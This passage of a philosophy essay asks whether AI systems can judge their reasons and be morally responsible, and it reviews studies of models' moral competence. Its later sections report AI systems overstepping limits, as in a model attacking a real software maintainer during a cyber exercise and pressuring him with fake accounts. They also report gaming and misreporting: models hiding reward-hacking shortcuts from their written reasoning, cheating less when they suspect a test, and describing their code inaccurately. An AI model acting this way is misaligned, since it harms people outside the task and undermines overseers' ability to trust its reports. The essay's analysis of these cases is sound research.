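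One reply to people who find the conclusion absurd is that it would still be interesting if a leading theory of blame or of desire had an absurd consequence. This is fair, but the reader can still reject the theory.

### Desire without judgement

The argument depends on the first premise, which allows an agent to be blameworthy even if it can't judge its reasons. Altehenger and colleagues choose Arpaly and Schroeder's theory partly for this reason. They set aside theories that explain quality of will by an agent's emotions or its judgements about what matters, because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make such judgements. If Watson is right that an action is attributable only to an agent with values, Tesber's desire for profit is not enough to make its actions attributable to it.

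The comparison with Travis doesn't settle this. Readers will assume that he knows what it is to lose one's life and could have asked himself whether a fare is worth a man's death, and they may blame him because he didn't care to ask. Altehenger and colleagues point out that several philosophers consider psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense, but Watson and Talbert hold this view partly because psychopaths can reflect on what they do or judge their reasons. Tesber is more like Psychlops, the creature that cares only about food and that Watson considers too simple to be malicious.

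Better support comes from the two-year-old who gives her teddy to a crying boy, and from Grace, the elephant who tried to help a dying stranger. If their kindness reflects well on them, an agent can deserve credit without ever having been able to judge its reasons. But people who admire this kindness presumably think the child and the elephant feel something for the sufferer. Under the functionalist and reward theories, Tesber has desires whether or not it feels anything, so one could give them credit and still doubt that Tesber cares about profit in the same sense.

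If these doubts can be answered, the account has different implications for different versions of the baker's agent. Suppose a separate filter deleted the sentence about the double payment. None of the agent's desires would explain the omission, so the omission wouldn't reflect on the agent, though it might reflect on whoever installed the filter.

Suppose instead that the agent stayed silent because it predicted the news would upset the baker, and it intrinsically wants people not to be upset. Altehenger and colleagues say that a healthcare robot with an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering could show good will, so the agent's silence might show some good will too. But it would also show too little concern for telling the truth, and different training could easily have given the agent enough concern to report the mistake. On their account, the agent is therefore blameworthy for being dishonest,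 even if it was also being kind.

However, the agent might want only high ratings, having learned that upset clients give low ones. It would then write the same summary without any good will towards the baker. One way to tell the difference would be to let it learn that the baker never leaves ratings. An agent that wanted only ratings would then have no reason to stay silent, while one that wanted to spare him still would.

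On Watson's view, the silence would be the agent's own in either case only if the agent could ask whether sparing the baker's feelings is a reason to keep him from getting his £400 back.

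## Could a machine judge that a reason is a good one?

Suppose the baker's accounting agent does want to spare him bad news, and hides the double payment for that reason. To judge that this was a good reason, it would also have to weigh his distress against his claim to the £400, and be able to question how it weighed them and act differently as a result.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think at least part of judging reasons is easy for a machine. They argue that a machine could represent an action's moral valence (whether it is right, wrong or permissible) with a function that assigns one of these labels to each combination of actions and circumstances. The machine could also learn to adjust the function if it received suitable feedback.

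### What a list of right answers leaves out

The agent's function might return "wrong" for hiding a loss from a client and "permissible" for waiting until after a funeral to mention it. An agent that obeyed a reliable function like this would rarely do harm, but the function labels actions, while a judgement about a reason is about a consideration for or against an action. The baker's distress might be a real reason for silence even if silence is wrong overall, and the label "wrong" does not represent that. The label also does not show why the silence is wrong. One system might arrive at it by checking whether the client loses money, and another by looking up what regulators have punished.

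Programmers could improve the function by having it give each consideration a weight. Suppose the baker's distress counts 3 in favour of silence and his loss counts 8 against it. The agent would then represent the distress as favouring silence and weigh it against the loss, but it would still have no way to judge whether 3 was the right weight.

Feedback could change the number, but it would do so whether or not the number was mistaken. If the baker gave the agent a low rating whenever it brought bad news, the agent would learn to give his distress more weight. When the baker snaps at Nora for telling him about a loss, she can think that he is being unfair and that he still needed to know. The agent could question its weights as Nora can question hers only if it treated feedback as one more consideration, which it could sometimes reject.

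Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller discuss what a responsible agent must know. A function may be enough for knowing that an action is wrong, but not for judging the reasons that make it wrong.

### Recognising and understanding moral reasons

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines helping computer scientists build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated ability except phenomenal consciousness, so there would be nothing it is like to be the robot. Semler argues that the robot could still act, have moral concepts, and respond to and understand moral reasons, and that this would be enough to make it a moral agent.

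She divides responding to moral reasons into three abilities and illustrates two of them with Aleks, who is choosing a path home. He would injure a bystander on the quick path and hurt nobody on the slow one. If Aleks is sensitive to moral considerations, he will notice that the injury is morally relevant. If he also recognises moral reasons as reasons, he will count the injury against taking the quick path. The third ability is regulative control, which an agent has if it can weigh competing reasons and would decide differently if the reasons were different.

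Semler thinks a robot without consciousness could recognise a reason as long as the information "features as a reason in evaluating potential actions". A robot might meet that condition without judging reasons in the demanding sense. A navigation system that penalises any route on which it might injure someone also counts the injury against the quick path, and it will choose that path if the bystander moves away. In Semler's similar example of regulative control, a woman dividing money between two people would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other. Both the woman and the navigation system are adjusting to new facts. It would be better evidence that Aleks judges his reasons if he could reconsider how much a bruised shin matters compared with a longer walk, without learning anything new about either.

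Semler's account of moral understanding comes closer to this. She agrees that someone could recognise moral reasons, weigh them and act on them by following a rulebook, yet understand nothing. For understanding, she borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose that hiding the double payment is wrong because the money is the baker's and he cannot reclaim it unless he knows about the mistake. An agent that understands this can:

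1. follow someone else's explanation of why hiding it is wrong;
2. explain this in its own words;
3. conclude that hiding it is wrong from the fact that the baker needs to know in order to reclaim his money;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a client whose bank has overcharged her;
5. give the right explanation when told that hiding the payment is wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case too.

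An agent that had only memorised a rule about double payments would fail in the case of the overcharged client. An agent that only mapped actions to labels might get her case right but could not explain why. Semler points out that all six abilities involve reasoning and applying concepts, and that none of them obviously requires experience.

However, an agent might have all six abilities without using them to decide what to do. A language model could explain well why clients should hear about their losses while a separate filter deleted the bad news from its summaries. The model's understanding would have to influence what it does. Schlosser similarly requires that the reason people would give for an action be connected with what moves them.

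The list also covers explaining a correct judgement but not discovering that a judgement is incorrect. Suppose training has taught the agent that clients' comfort matters more than their money. It could explain fluently why silence is right and apply the same explanation to other clients. Hills would say that the agent does not understand, because its explanation is wrong, but this doesn't settle whether it could discover the mistake. The abilities on the list would help, because if the baker objected, the agent could follow his explanation and try it out on other cases. To have the evaluative capacity, it would also need to be able to give up its original view as a result.

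### Must an agent feel anything to judge its reasons?

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that zombies could not be moral agents and that algorithms are not, because neither can feel pleasure or pain. At most, an algorithm's values would be "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each one matters. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but Véliz thinks the person's difficulty would be an instruction to the robot and not a reason, partly because the robot does not know what aching arms feel like. She holds that agents can change course in response to reasons only if they can "feel the pull of reason".

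Véliz also gives examples of what algorithms cannot do. Some American for-profit colleges have used algorithms to find people in poor areas who had clicked on payday loan advertisements and might be persuaded to pay for a nearly worthless degree. The algorithms could not wonder whether it was right to prey on these people, or leave for more ethical work. Similarly, a killer robot could not become a pacifist after thinking about the harm it does.

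Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, lists what agents need to know right from wrong. They must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people without justification, see which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. For example, pointing a loaded gun at a person's head makes the principle against harm relevant. Himma thinks all these abilities presuppose consciousness. He also argues that it makes sense to praise or censure only beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

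Semler also discusses Raffaele Rodogno's argument that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light from everything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people make. But he thinks she could not grasp how colours are connected with moods, because that connection depends on how colours look.

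These philosophers disagree with Semler partly about consciousness and partly about evaluation. Zombies help to separate the two disagreements because they would do and say whatever a human being would, but without being conscious. If a machine lacks something that a zombie would have, the problem is how the machine evaluates its reasons, and better engineering might solve it. If a zombie would lack it too, the problem is consciousness, and improving the machine's reasoning wouldn't help.

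| What a machine might lack | Would a zombie lack it? | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to question its objectives (Véliz) | No, as far as anyone could observe | Evaluation |
| Knowledge of what pain feels like (Véliz) | Yes | Consciousness |
| The ability to see which facts make a principle relevant (Himma) | No, as far as anyone could observe | Evaluation |
| Pride and shame (Himma) | Yes | Consciousness, as a condition for praise and blame |
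| The ability to make certain inferences about wrongness (Rodogno) | No, as far as anyone could observe | Evaluation, though Rodogno thinks these inferences depend on feelings |

If an argument turns some human soldiers into pacifists, their zombie counterparts would also put down their weapons after hearing it. Véliz would say that the zombies only appear to question their objectives, since they have no feelings to motivate them. But the killer robot would not put down its weapons, so its problem is not only that it has no feelings.

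Véliz wrote that people cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. This describes the colleges' algorithms well but is less true of language models. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out that people can often change what these models do by reasoning with them. A model that changes its answer may only be giving in to the user, but nobody had to reprogram it.

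Véliz also objects that an algorithm may follow a proxy instead of what its programmer cares about. A programmer who wanted an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. An exception for vaccinations would solve that problem, but the algorithm would still be avoiding tears rather than suffering. This is a good objection to fixed rules and weights, but it would not apply to an agent that could ask why crying usually matters and see that, with vaccination, it matters less than protection from disease.

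### Experience as evidence

According to Semler, Himma also thinks deliberation requires consciousness. This is most plausible if "consciousness" means access consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if its content is available for reasoning and guiding action, whether or not it feels like anything. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think this is the kind of consciousness that matters for the information responsible agents need, but they leave open whether awareness of an action as one's own also involves experience. Neil Levy goes further and holds that responsibility does not require experience at all. Madva (2019) disputes this in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*. An agent could hardly weigh the baker's distress against his loss if information about one of them were unavailable to it, but it is less clear why the agent would also have to feel something.

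Véliz thinks people can understand that labour pains are bad without having given birth, but not without some idea of what pain is like. Semler replies that people's own experience contributes less to their moral understanding than it seems to. Someone who has only been sad can't work out from that what depression is like, and people can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they can't imagine being one. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad.

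Semler acknowledges that everyone in these examples has felt something, and that her claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Even someone who cannot imagine being an octopus knows what it is to feel bad. This knowledge might matter most when an agent questions a reason. Suppose someone argues that pain is only a warning signal and matters no more than a low-battery alert. A person can remember a toothache and reject the argument. A machine that had never felt anything would have to rely on what people say about pain and on whatever else it valued.

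The machine could still judge the argument. Watson thinks that people, too, can question one of their values only by relying on their other values. A colour-blind man can also find out which tomatoes are ripe by asking. But the machine would have to rely on what people tell it about something that most people know first-hand. This suggests that experience provides evidence for moral judgements, but not that an agent must have experiences to make them.

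Rodogno's example of the blind woman suggests something similar. Semler replies that she does have the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people, or guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. With her device, she could even correct a sighted person who had misjudged a colour in bad light. But no device detects wrongness, so a machine that had learned the concept from people's moral verdicts could correct one of those verdicts only by reasoning from others. People sometimes do this too, as when they decide that their disgust at something harmless was no reason to condemn it.

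### Empathy and motivation

Others think that moral understanding requires empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, the ability to share it. She argues that moral agents need affective empathy, citing psychopaths, who have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may lack moral agency for other reasons, such as poor self-government.

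Semler thinks that an agent with only cognitive empathy could still take everyone's feelings into account in its reasoning. This is true, but a swindler also takes his victims' feelings into account, in order to exploit them. An agent that judges its reasons morally must see that feelings matter for the sake of the people who have them. Semler may be right that an agent can see this without sharing those feelings, but having accurate beliefs about them does not guarantee that it will.

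A judgement about reasons must also be able to change what the agent does. Véliz agrees with Hume that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and she thinks that only a being with feelings can have the motivation that is also needed. Semler accepts that moral agents need motivation but denies that it must be a feeling. Most philosophers reject the theory that people do everything for their own pleasure, which would imply that a being that felt no pleasure had no motive to help anyone. Semler suggests that a robot without feelings could want other people to do well. It might even want more things for them than for itself, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying its selfish desires.

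As with Tesber, the self-driving taxi, whether the robot could really want this depends on whether desire involves a disposition to feel pleasure.

### Endorsing a moral rule, or rejecting it

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, sets aside whether artificial agents could be phenomenally conscious and asks how their beliefs would have to be organised for them to deserve moral praise. His example is MU14, a maintenance robot at a military base. Frank, a colleague who is slightly drunk and in a bad mood, is blocking a doorway and refuses to move. MU14 has a built-in taser and three relevant beliefs:

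- **Belief A:** Tasering Frank would be an effective way to clear the doorway.
- **Belief B:** Tasering Frank would be morally wrong in these circumstances.
- **Belief C:** It is good to accept belief B as a valid assessment of what belief A recommends.

MU14 endorses the rule against tasering colleagues because it holds belief C. If it spared Frank only to avoid punishment, it would be obeying the rule without endorsing it. The designers may have given MU14 a desire to follow moral rules, but if they had made that desire permanent, MU14 could not reason about morality for itself. Podschwadek admits that people seldom go through all three steps. They often act from habit, but they can question the rules they have learned.

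Belief B is the kind of verdict that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's function could provide, and belief C adds an attitude towards that verdict. But designers could install belief C as easily as belief B. The important thing is that MU14 could give up belief C if it found a good reason to. It might not even need a belief about its own beliefs, because it could ask whether Frank's pain really matters more than getting through the door, and that question is about Frank and the door.

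An agent that can endorse moral rules can also reject them. Podschwadek thinks that a clever artificial agent might soon find reasons to reject them, because moral rules are not very consistent and leave many situations undecided. The agent might try to improve the rules, or improvise where they give no guidance. But it might also give more weight to non-moral considerations, or abandon morality altogether.

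Yet gaps in a set of rules are a poor reason to abandon the considerations behind the rules. MU14's rules may not cover pushing past Frank, but a shock would still hurt him. The risk that Podschwadek describes is therefore greatest for an agent that cares about rules only because they are rules. An agent that has judged for itself that Frank's pain matters would still have a reason to spare him, even if it lost confidence in the rules. But an agent may judge badly, and it might accept a clever argument that his pain doesn't matter.

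To avoid this risk, manufacturers might try to stop an agent from questioning its moral rules while leaving it free to question everything else. Podschwadek doubts that this is technically possible. Even if it were, he thinks the agent would deserve no praise, because it could not break the rules. It would be good only in the sense that it serves its purpose well, as a sharp knife does.

Wolf would disagree about why the agent deserves no praise, since she gives credit even to people who are too kind to see the attraction of cruelty. By the same reasoning, MU14 could deserve credit if it could not bring itself to taser Frank because it understood why his pain matters. On this view, the manufacturers' agent deserves no praise because it would have followed a cruel rule just as faithfully.

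### Commitment under changing conditions

It would be hard to tell whether a real machine endorsed anything in this way. Some researchers have tried to read language models' beliefs from their internal states, but Fleig-Goldstein cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that such methods could fail when a sentence was negated. Fleig-Goldstein therefore proposes a behavioural test meant to show whether a system has a normative commitment without first identifying its beliefs.

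Being committed to a norm involves more than tending to follow it. Committed people may fail, but they are ready to accept criticism and try to do better. The test looks for something similar and works roughly as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a goal, such as winning at chess or obeying traffic laws, and the conditions in which the system will pursue it.
2. The experimenter identifies the system's constraints, which are facts about it that limit its performance, such as a small memory or misleading information in its prompt.
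3. A system is resource-rational if it does as well as is possible for any system with those constraints.
4. The experimenter then adds, removes or changes a constraint.
5. If the system changes its strategy when necessary, so that it is still doing as well as it can, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal.

For example, a rule of thumb that works well for a chess program that looks five moves ahead may work poorly if the program can look fifty moves ahead. A program with the meta-reflective capacity would then replace the rule. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal, and that the commitment is stronger the wider the range of changes it can survive.

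Three vegans can all be committed to veganism, but to different degrees. One will eat meat if she is very hungry and nothing else is available, the second only if he is starving on a desert island, and the third not even then. Fleig-Goldstein counts one commitment as stronger than another only if everything that would defeat the stronger one would also defeat the weaker one, and something else would defeat only the weaker one. Some commitments therefore can't be ranked. Someone who eats meat only when a restaurant serves nothing else is neither more nor less committed than someone who eats it only to avoid an awkward scene.

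The test can also distinguish people who behave alike. Suppose two vegans would both eat meat to survive. One would think it wrong but be unable to resist, while the other thinks veganism allows exceptions for survival. Training in self-control might stop the first from eating the meat, but it would not affect the second.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models already have limited commitments. If a user told GPT-3, an early model, that 3 + 3 was 7, it would often agree and apologise. Its successor, GPT-4, insisted that the answer was 6, which Fleig-Goldstein counts as a limited commitment to being rational. By contrast, when users asked some image generators for a room with no elephant, the generators drew one with an elephant. When users complained, the generators apologised and drew another elephant. Newer models do better, but Fleig-Goldstein says they still make similar mistakes.

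One odd result of the test is that a smart toaster would be committed to making toast if it got more bread when it ran out and found a way to make toast even when someone had unplugged it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, but adds that such a weak commitment would not make the toaster responsible for anything. To be responsible, a system would need commitments to the relevant norms that fail only in ways people can excuse or forgive. A driver may have an excuse for missing a speed limit sign if another car was overtaking dangerously, but a driver who keeps driving drunk is not competent to drive.

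A more serious difficulty is that a system can pursue a goal persistently without being able to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. The experimenter chooses the goal, and the test measures how well the system keeps pursuing it. A killer robot that kept finding its targets after losing half its sensors would do well on the test, even though, like the killer robot Véliz describes, it could not question its mission.

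The test could even count against an agent that judges its reasons. Suppose a vegan thinks carefully about whether mussels can suffer, decides they can't, and starts eating them. If the test measures her by the goal of avoiding all animal products, she now does worse, just as she would if she had given in to hunger. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that she was always committed to a different goal, such as not causing suffering. But to choose the right goal, the experimenter would already have to know what she values, which is part of what the test was supposed to reveal.

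A better goal for testing the evaluative capacity might be to give up a reason when, and only when, there is a good argument against it. Fleig-Goldstein allows that systems can be committed to norms of reasoning as well as to goals like making toast. An experimenter could tell the baker's agent that the money belongs to the baker and that he would rather be upset than lose it, and on another occasion that the baker's distress doesn't matter because he was born on a Tuesday. The experimenter could repeat both arguments when the agent had less time, or when someone was pressing it to agree.

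The experimenter would have to decide in advance which arguments were good. People disagree about many moral arguments, but they would agree about the Tuesday one. If the first argument changed the agent's mind and the second did not, and the agent then began to tell other clients about their losses too, it would be doing much of what Nora does when she reconsiders her reasons.

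## What do tests show about how present AI models handle reasons?

A current language model asked whether an assistant may hide a £400 loss from a client will very probably answer no, because the money belongs to the client. That is a good reason, but the model may give it only because people who write about such cases usually do. A model that answers well could still leave the double payment out of the baker's summary.

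### Moral performance and moral competence

In the 2026 *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site run by May's university. Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices to protect his reputation, performs well without being competent.

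This kind of competence requires more than taking something as a reason in the minimal sense, since the right considerations must guide the agent. But the agent need not be able to question those considerations, so it could be competent without the evaluative capacity.

May and his co-authors describe several obstacles to testing for competence. Models were trained on text that includes the standard test questions and discussions of the answers, so they may simply remember a right answer. The remedy is to write new questions, including some that a model will get wrong if it guesses what the questioner wants to hear.

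Models' answers can also change with the format of a question. In one case that May and his co-authors cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the responses. A model whose choice changes with the labels is not responding only to the considerations in the question.

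A competent model should also change its answers when the context changes in a morally relevant way, and only then. For example, it is usually wrong to lie to one's spouse, but not when planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. The last obstacle, which May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can solve, is that moral norms vary between cultures, so testers may disagree about which answers are right.

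What a tester could learn about the baker's agent depends on what they ask and what they vary.

| What the tester does | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Asks whether hiding the loss is wrong | Whether the agent knows the accepted verdict |
| Asks why it is wrong | Whether the agent can cite a good reason |
| Lets the agent keep the accounts, and varies whether the baker loses money | Whether his loss guides its choice, as the minimal sense requires |
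| Varies something irrelevant, such as the day of the week | Whether something other than a good reason guides its choice |
| Keeps the facts the same, and offers good and bad arguments about what they count for | Whether it can revise its judgement of a reason, as the demanding sense requires |

### Picking out what matters

Most researchers have asked models only for verdicts and justifications. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications. Only one required the model to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. In the others, the question writer had already picked out the relevant facts.

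An agent at work doesn't get this help. The baker's agent would see the double payment as two lines among hundreds in a bank statement, with no sign that it raised a question about honesty.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with six language models, run to find out how much the help matters. In the first, the models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 moral scenarios from published collections. They had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. The researchers chose the best human response to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses and said which was better on each of the five tasks.

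No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any task, and four did better at picking out relevant features. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best at this. Raters would prefer its answer to the human one an estimated 58 per cent of the time.

In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished scenarios that contained no morally loaded words and mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Raters would prefer the answer of the weakest model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only about 41 per cent of the time. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features they had listed and at drawing conclusions.

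This fits the idea that standard tests do part of the model's task for it, but the evidence has weaknesses. A new group of people responded to the new scenarios, so the models may have looked worse partly because the human answers were better. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had rewritten the scenarios. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that they have no special skill at this or that the raters could not recognise it. All six models are also far weaker than those of late 2026, so the experiments are more useful for designing tests than for showing what present models miss.

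An agent has to notice a consideration before it can take it as a reason in either sense. But a model that lists the right considerations in an answer may not act on them when it has a task to complete.

### What models write before and after they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can assess the reasoning as well as the verdict. Chiu and colleagues designed *MOREBENCH* (2025) to do this. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 expert-written criteria for assessing the reasoning, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab, the Australian research group that Kilov belongs to. On average, models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning.

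MINT Lab infers that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them. The scores alone don't establish this, because the criteria about harm may be easier to meet. The scores are still some evidence about whether models can judge their reasons in the demanding sense, since an agent that reasons badly about its considerations will have trouble discovering that one of them is bad.

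MINT Lab also reports a 2025 study in which Samway and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whom to save from a runaway trolley. The researchers sorted the models' rationales into 16 types. The reasoning that models produced before answering referred more to duties and rights, while the explanations they gave afterwards referred more to consequences.

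A model produces each word partly in response to the words before it, so reasoning before an answer can affect it, but an explanation after it cannot. The shift is therefore a reason to distrust the explanations, but it doesn't prove them false. Someone might think hard about duties, decide that saving five people matters more, and truthfully mention only the five people when asked. If the model chose based on the numbers, its choice should change when both groups are the same size.

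More capable models appealed more to consequences when the groups differed in size, and more to duties when the groups were the same size. MINT Lab regards this as a sign of more sophisticated rationalisation. We would also expect it of a sensible person, since the number of deaths gives no reason to choose either option when it is the same for both.

Even reasoning that comes before an answer may leave out what the model is acting on. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, describes a small training run that penalised signs of such shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words related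 to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run and was not used in any model Google released. Still, it shows that training can make the considerations a model writes about differ from those that guide it. Just as the trainee who says "I didn't want to upset them" has learned which reasons sound respectable, this model seems to have learned which ones to leave out. Schlosser ties an agent's reasons to those it is disposed to cite, so he would probably doubt that the model considered the unmentioned shortcuts justified.

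### Attacking someone the model called real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

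During the attack, the model wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it acted on that belief, it made a factual mistake, and its behaviour would tell us little about how it judges reasons. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the task from a point just before the attack.

On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated results, so that it could not harm anyone, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

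With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. The attacks mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

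The harm to a real person therefore doesn't seem to have been a reason for the model even in the minimal sense, though the result shows only that the harm didn't count for enough to change what the model did. If the model was almost certain to attack anyway, the harm could have counted against attacking without preventing it, just as a small tax on cigarettes may not stop a heavy smoker.

The model's answers are also weaker evidence about the demanding sense than they seem. In saying that an attack would hurt someone, the model stated a fact, one that the robber who wanted beer also knew about the petrol station attendant. Its other answer, that the attack was outside the exercise, applied a rule. Neither answer shows that the model judged the maintainer's interests to be a reason against the attack.

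Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replays on seven models, and six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

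### Different reasons for holding back

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises, in which each model could try to attack someone outside its task. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attempted it.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 look equally good on performance, but they wrote different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If that reasoning is accurate, GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

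Opus 5.5 may also have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much these models' behaviour has improved and how much the models have become better at recognising tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task that gave them the opportunity, with and without being told that they were being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without being told, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

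The obvious explanation is that Fable 5.2 behaves well partly because it thinks someone is checking, as Kant's grocer does. But the line may also have given the model information about what the user wanted. Similarly, a person in an office game where everyone bluffs might stop because they heard the game was really an exercise in honesty, not because they feared getting caught. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

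peralice also came across a failure of self-report. At first, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest about its solutions that peralice suspected the automatic graders of wrongly marking it as a cheat. In fact the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match its code. Anyone who had relied on the descriptions would have concluded that it was following the rules.

### Weakness of will and making excuses

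People also say one thing and do another, and they may judge particular cases differently from what their general principles suggest. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues compared answers to general questions about moral values with judgements of specific cases. For people, the general answers accounted for between 17 and 38 per cent of the variation in the specific judgements. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now very old models, they accounted for between 1 and 10 per cent. The models were less consistent than the people, but even the people's general answers left most of the variation unexplained.

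In the replays, Mythos 5 answered the question in one run and attacked in another that started from the same summary. The attacking run may never have included the judgement that the other run expressed. If so, the attack was not weakness of will, which means acting against a judgement one holds at the time.

Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which the model attacked. In the other runs, the harm may not have come up, as the bourbon didn't for Randy. Google's experiment is a reason for caution, since a model can act on something it doesn't mention. It might also ignore something it has considered.

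In other runs, Mythos 5 behaved more as if it were making excuses, often arguing from poor evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

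Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing the task, though they say their evidence is indirect. Nora did something similar when she put off ringing the baker for weeks and told herself she was too busy.

A person's excuses can show that they recognize a reason to act differently. Nora would not need the excuse of being busy if she thought there was no reason to ring. Similarly, a model that argues its target is simulated seems to treat harm to a real person as a reason against the attack. This is the best sign in the replays of anything like the demanding sense, but it is a weak one. The model may have learned from human writing that people say such things before doing what they want, or it may only have been checking whether the rules of the exercise allowed that target. And if the attack had seemed acceptable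 because the model believed nobody was real, strong evidence against that belief should have stopped it.

The comparison with people shows that we can't infer from these failures that a model lacks the evaluative capacity. Nora has it even while she is making excuses. We know this because a colleague's challenge was enough to make her reconsider and ring the baker. A model's good answer to a direct question is weaker evidence of the capacity, because it may come from the many good answers in its training data and have no effect on what the model does next.

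A test closer to Nora's case would interrupt the model during the task, ask whether the harm to the maintainer is a reason to stop, and then let it continue with its answer still in context. If it stopped, the tester could check whether it also spared other people in tasks where nobody had asked. The instruction not to attack doesn't provide this evidence, because a model can obey an instruction without judging anything. Showing that a model will adopt a different moral outlook on request isn't enough either, for the same reason. Snoswell and colleagues found that 13 of the 69 papers they reviewed had tested this.

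## Would judging its reasons make a machine responsible?

Suppose the baker's agent can judge its reasons. It judged that the baker's distress was a good enough reason to hide the double payment, though a good argument could have changed its mind. If Nora had done this, the baker could resent her. Several philosophers think the agent would still lack something Nora has.

### Values that someone else installed

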